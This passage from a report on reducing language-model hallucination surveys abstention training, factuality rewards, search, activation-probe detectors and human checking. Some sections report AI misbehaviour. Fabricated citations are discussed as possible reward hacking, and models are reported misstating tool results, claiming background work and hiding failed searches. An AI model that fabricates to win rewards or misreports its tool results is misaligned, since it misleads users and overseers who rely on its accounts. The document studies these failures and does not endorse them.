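| Right-or-wrong reward | Yes | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Reward that allows abstention | Yes | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

This is good evidence for the incentive argument, at least for short answers, because only the reward differed between the two trained versions. The right-or-wrong reward almost eliminated abstention. The other reward cut errors by more than half and only slightly reduced right answers, although the drop was larger for Qwen2.5 7B, whose right answers without documents fell from 22.7% to 18.6%.

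A detector would still have many wrong answers to find. Without documents, 40% of the answers the trained Llama model chose to give were wrong, down from 62%. On the hardest set of questions, about two-thirds were wrong.

A fixed penalty also gives a model a single level of caution, which may suit a trivia game but not a hospital. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) instead trains models to follow a confidence target stated in the prompt, as Kalai and colleagues proposed, and reports that this largely preserves their general abilities. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

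Encouraging a model too strongly to abstain could leave it stuck refusing everything. If every sampled answer is "I don't know", all of them earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) is about this kind of collapse and how to repair it.

### Objections to the incentive argument

Abstention training does little about wrong answers that a model gives with high confidence. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points to the popular misconceptions that models repeat on TruthfulQA. A model with 95% confidence in a misconception will state it even when the penalty for a wrong answer is 9.

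*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) raises a stronger objection. It argues that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, has no mechanism for detecting that information is missing, so reliable abstention needs an external gate that decides whether the model may answer. Such a gate let no false answers through in the paper's tests, but this shows only that it worked on those data sets, not that better incentives can't help. The claim about transformers is also hard to reconcile with the evidence that activations differ between familiar and invented names, and that training on a different reward cut errors sharply. The objection is more convincing as a warning that incentives alone won't bring errors to zero. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) uses the theory of computation to reach a compatible conclusion, that abstention turns this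 obstacle into a trade-off between avoiding errors and answering more questions.

The most relevant test for fabricated entities concerns references. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, gave 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open models, saved at different stages of training. The fabrication rate was 4.8% for versions that had only learned to predict text and 56.7% for those with further training. The effect of asking for citations was 47.8 points higher in the second group, partly because the first group fabricated less when asked. A control prompt that asked for an equally long answer had a smaller effect, so length didn't fully explain the result.

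Naboulsi also trained a simple model to choose between answers using only surface features of their citations, without checking whether the sources existed. It chose the further-trained models' answers 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. An evaluator who counts references without looking them up would therefore reward fabrication. Naboulsi's conclusion about whether such rewards cause fabrication is still "possibly, but not proven", because the increase wasn't concentrated on the questions where the incentive to fabricate should be strongest, and the models may simply have been following the instruction to cite something. An experiment that changed the reward during training would settle the question. Wei and colleagues ran one for short answers, but not for references.

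### Rewarding accurate answers

Training on people's preferences doesn't reliably reward accuracy because, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes, raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Factuality training replaces or supplements the raters' judgement with a check against sources. The Goodfire system used probes to avoid that check because it is expensive, but other projects run it.

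In *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (2025), Wen, Lou and colleagues have the model split its own answers into atomic facts and judge each one against outside sources for truth and informativeness. They then turn these judgments into rewards for individual tokens. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses a much simpler reward, which is 1 if retrieved evidence supports everything in the answer and 0 otherwise.

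The simple reward is harder to exploit by padding an answer with easy facts, but it encourages the model to say less. If each entity has a 98% chance of being right, an answer with 40 entities has a 45% chance of earning the reward, and one with 10 entities has an 82% chance. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* counters this by penalising the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Wen and colleagues address the problem more directly by rewarding informativeness.

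Both methods leave the errors that their checkers miss, and a strict checker may also discourage true statements about obscure people.

### Searching while answering

Search helps most with the facts that are hardest to learn from training text, since a birthday that appears in one obituary may still be easy to find. Two charts from the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, allow a direct comparison for gpt-5-thinking:

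| Test | Without search | With search | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, questions about concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 36% |
| LongFact, questions about objects | 1.4% | 0.8% | 43% |
| FActScore (biographies) | 3.7% | 1.0% | 73% |

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking with search had a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five fields, including law, finance and current events. The company's cards for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra don't compare the same model with and without search, so the effect of search on the newest models is less clear.

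Search doesn't always reduce errors. When Wei and colleagues supplied documents to the Llama model without abstention training, its right answers rose from 32.1% to 37.7%, but its wrong answers also rose slightly, from 53.1% to 54.1%. The documents apparently led it to answer questions it would otherwise have declined. They helped much more when the model was also trained to abstain. Kalai and colleagues point out that if a search finds nothing useful, a test that doesn't penalize wrong answers still rewards a guess.

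A model can also misreport what it found. Naboulsi cites an earlier study in which commercial legal research tools fabricated 17% to 33% of the time, even though they searched a case-law database first. In a large sample of real traffic, OpenAI classed 1.6% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's responses as deceptive, which includes misstating what a tool returned and fabricating facts or citations. The category also covers unrelated behaviour, such as claiming to work in the background, so the rate for misreported sources must be lower.

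The GPT-6 Astra card describes a more specific test. OpenAI gave models tasks that normally require a search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted how often the final message failed to mention this. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. Newer models can evidently be much more honest about a failed search, but the test doesn't cover the harder case in which the search works and the model cites a page for something the page doesn't say. Detectors such as HaluGate, which compare an answer with its sources, are designed for that case.

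### Human checking

A person who reads a court decision can find relational errors that no entity detector would flag. But checking 60 entities at a minute each takes an hour, and reading the cases takes far longer. People therefore choose what to check, and the same preference for confident text that distorts training probably affects that choice too.

A detector's flags can guide that choice, but firms that file briefs or publish medical advice should still check every citation and dose, using the flags only to decide which to check first.

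### How the layers combine

Suppose that an assistant without search would produce 100 fabricated entities. Search prevents half of them, and a detector catches 56% of the remaining 50, the recall of the Goodfire system's monitoring. That leaves

100 × (1 − 0.50) × (1 − 0.56) = 22

The calculation assumes that the detector does as well on errors that survive search as on errors in general. It probably does worse. A model is more likely to search when it is unsure, and uncertain guesses are also the easiest errors to detect. This invented breakdown has the same overall rates:

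| | Guesses about unfamiliar facts | Errors based on a strong association | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrications without search | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Left after search | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Share the detector catches | 80% | 20% | |
| Left after search and detection | 4 | 24 | 28 |

The detector would catch 56 of the original 100, but only 22 of the 50 that survive search, so 28 remain.

Cheang and colleagues' results on strong associations support this, as does the failure of uncertainty measures on confident, repeated errors, which Pesaranghader and Li also warn about. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) cites evidence that longer reasoning can improve a model's recall of facts while making its remaining errors harder for detectors to find. Abstention training should have a similar effect, since it removes the answers the model was least sure of. But no study has measured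 the overlap for a current assistant with search, and a detector that also reads the retrieved pages might do better than these figures suggest.

A model may also fail to fix errors that have been detected. The Goodfire model corrected or retracted only about 32 of every 56 false entities that its monitoring flagged. At that rate, the system in the first calculation would fix 16 of the 28 errors it caught, leaving 34 false entities in the text.

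Each earlier layer also lowers the base rate, which reduces the detector's precision. The example detector above has 70% recall and a 10% false positive rate. If search lowers the base rate from 2% to 1%, that detector's precision falls from 12.5% to about 7%.

### Who can use which measure

| Measure | Provider with the model's weights | Company using an API | End user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention or factuality training | Yes | Only if the provider offers fine-tuning | No |
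| Probe on the model's activations | Yes | No, but it can run a probe on an observer model | No |
| Token probabilities | Yes | If the provider reveals them | No |
| Comparing repeated answers | Yes | Yes, at extra cost | By asking again in a new chat |
| Search while answering | Yes | Yes | If the product offers it |
| Registry lookup | Yes | Yes | By hand |
| Human checking | Samples of traffic | Samples, or every important document | Yes |

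A company that runs an open model on its own computers belongs in the first column. Providers of closed models have the most options. At least one, OpenAI, already serves public models (GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra) with activation classifiers that can stop an unsafe answer while the model is producing it. These classifiers target sensitive subjects, not false names, but they show that live monitoring of activations is practical at scale.

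Companies and users can also put a confidence target in the prompt, but a model without suitable training may not follow it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

### Whether better models will make detectors unnecessary

The case against investing in detectors is stronger than it was in 2025. GPT-6 Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations that users had flagged, and search already reduces some error rates to about 1%. OpenAI argues that estimating confidence correctly takes much less computation than answering correctly, so models could be trained to decline questions they are unsure about well before they can answer everything. Detector flags also become less reliable as errors become rarer. If 0.5% of entities are false, only about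 3% of the example detector's flags are correct, and few users would tolerate so many false alarms.

People who expect monitoring to remain necessary can point out that some questions have no available answer, so accuracy will never reach 100%, as OpenAI acknowledges. New models also don't always make fewer mistakes in every respect, as the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 show. Even if only 0.5% of entities were false, a service that gives a million answers a day, with 60 entities each, would produce 300,000 false entities daily.

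Low precision matters less for monitoring than for warnings. At a base rate of 0.5%, a reviewer who checks random entities finds one fabrication in every 200 lookups, while a reviewer who checks the example detector's flags finds one in about 29.

Warnings to users are therefore likely to lose their value first, particularly in general chat products with good search. They will stay useful longer in law and medicine, where catching one false entity can justify many wasted lookups, and in systems that can't search. Elsewhere, warnings will remain useful only if detectors improve about as fast as models do. At a base rate of 0.5%, a detector with 70% recall would need a false positive rate of about 0.35%, instead of today's 10%, for half its flags to be right.
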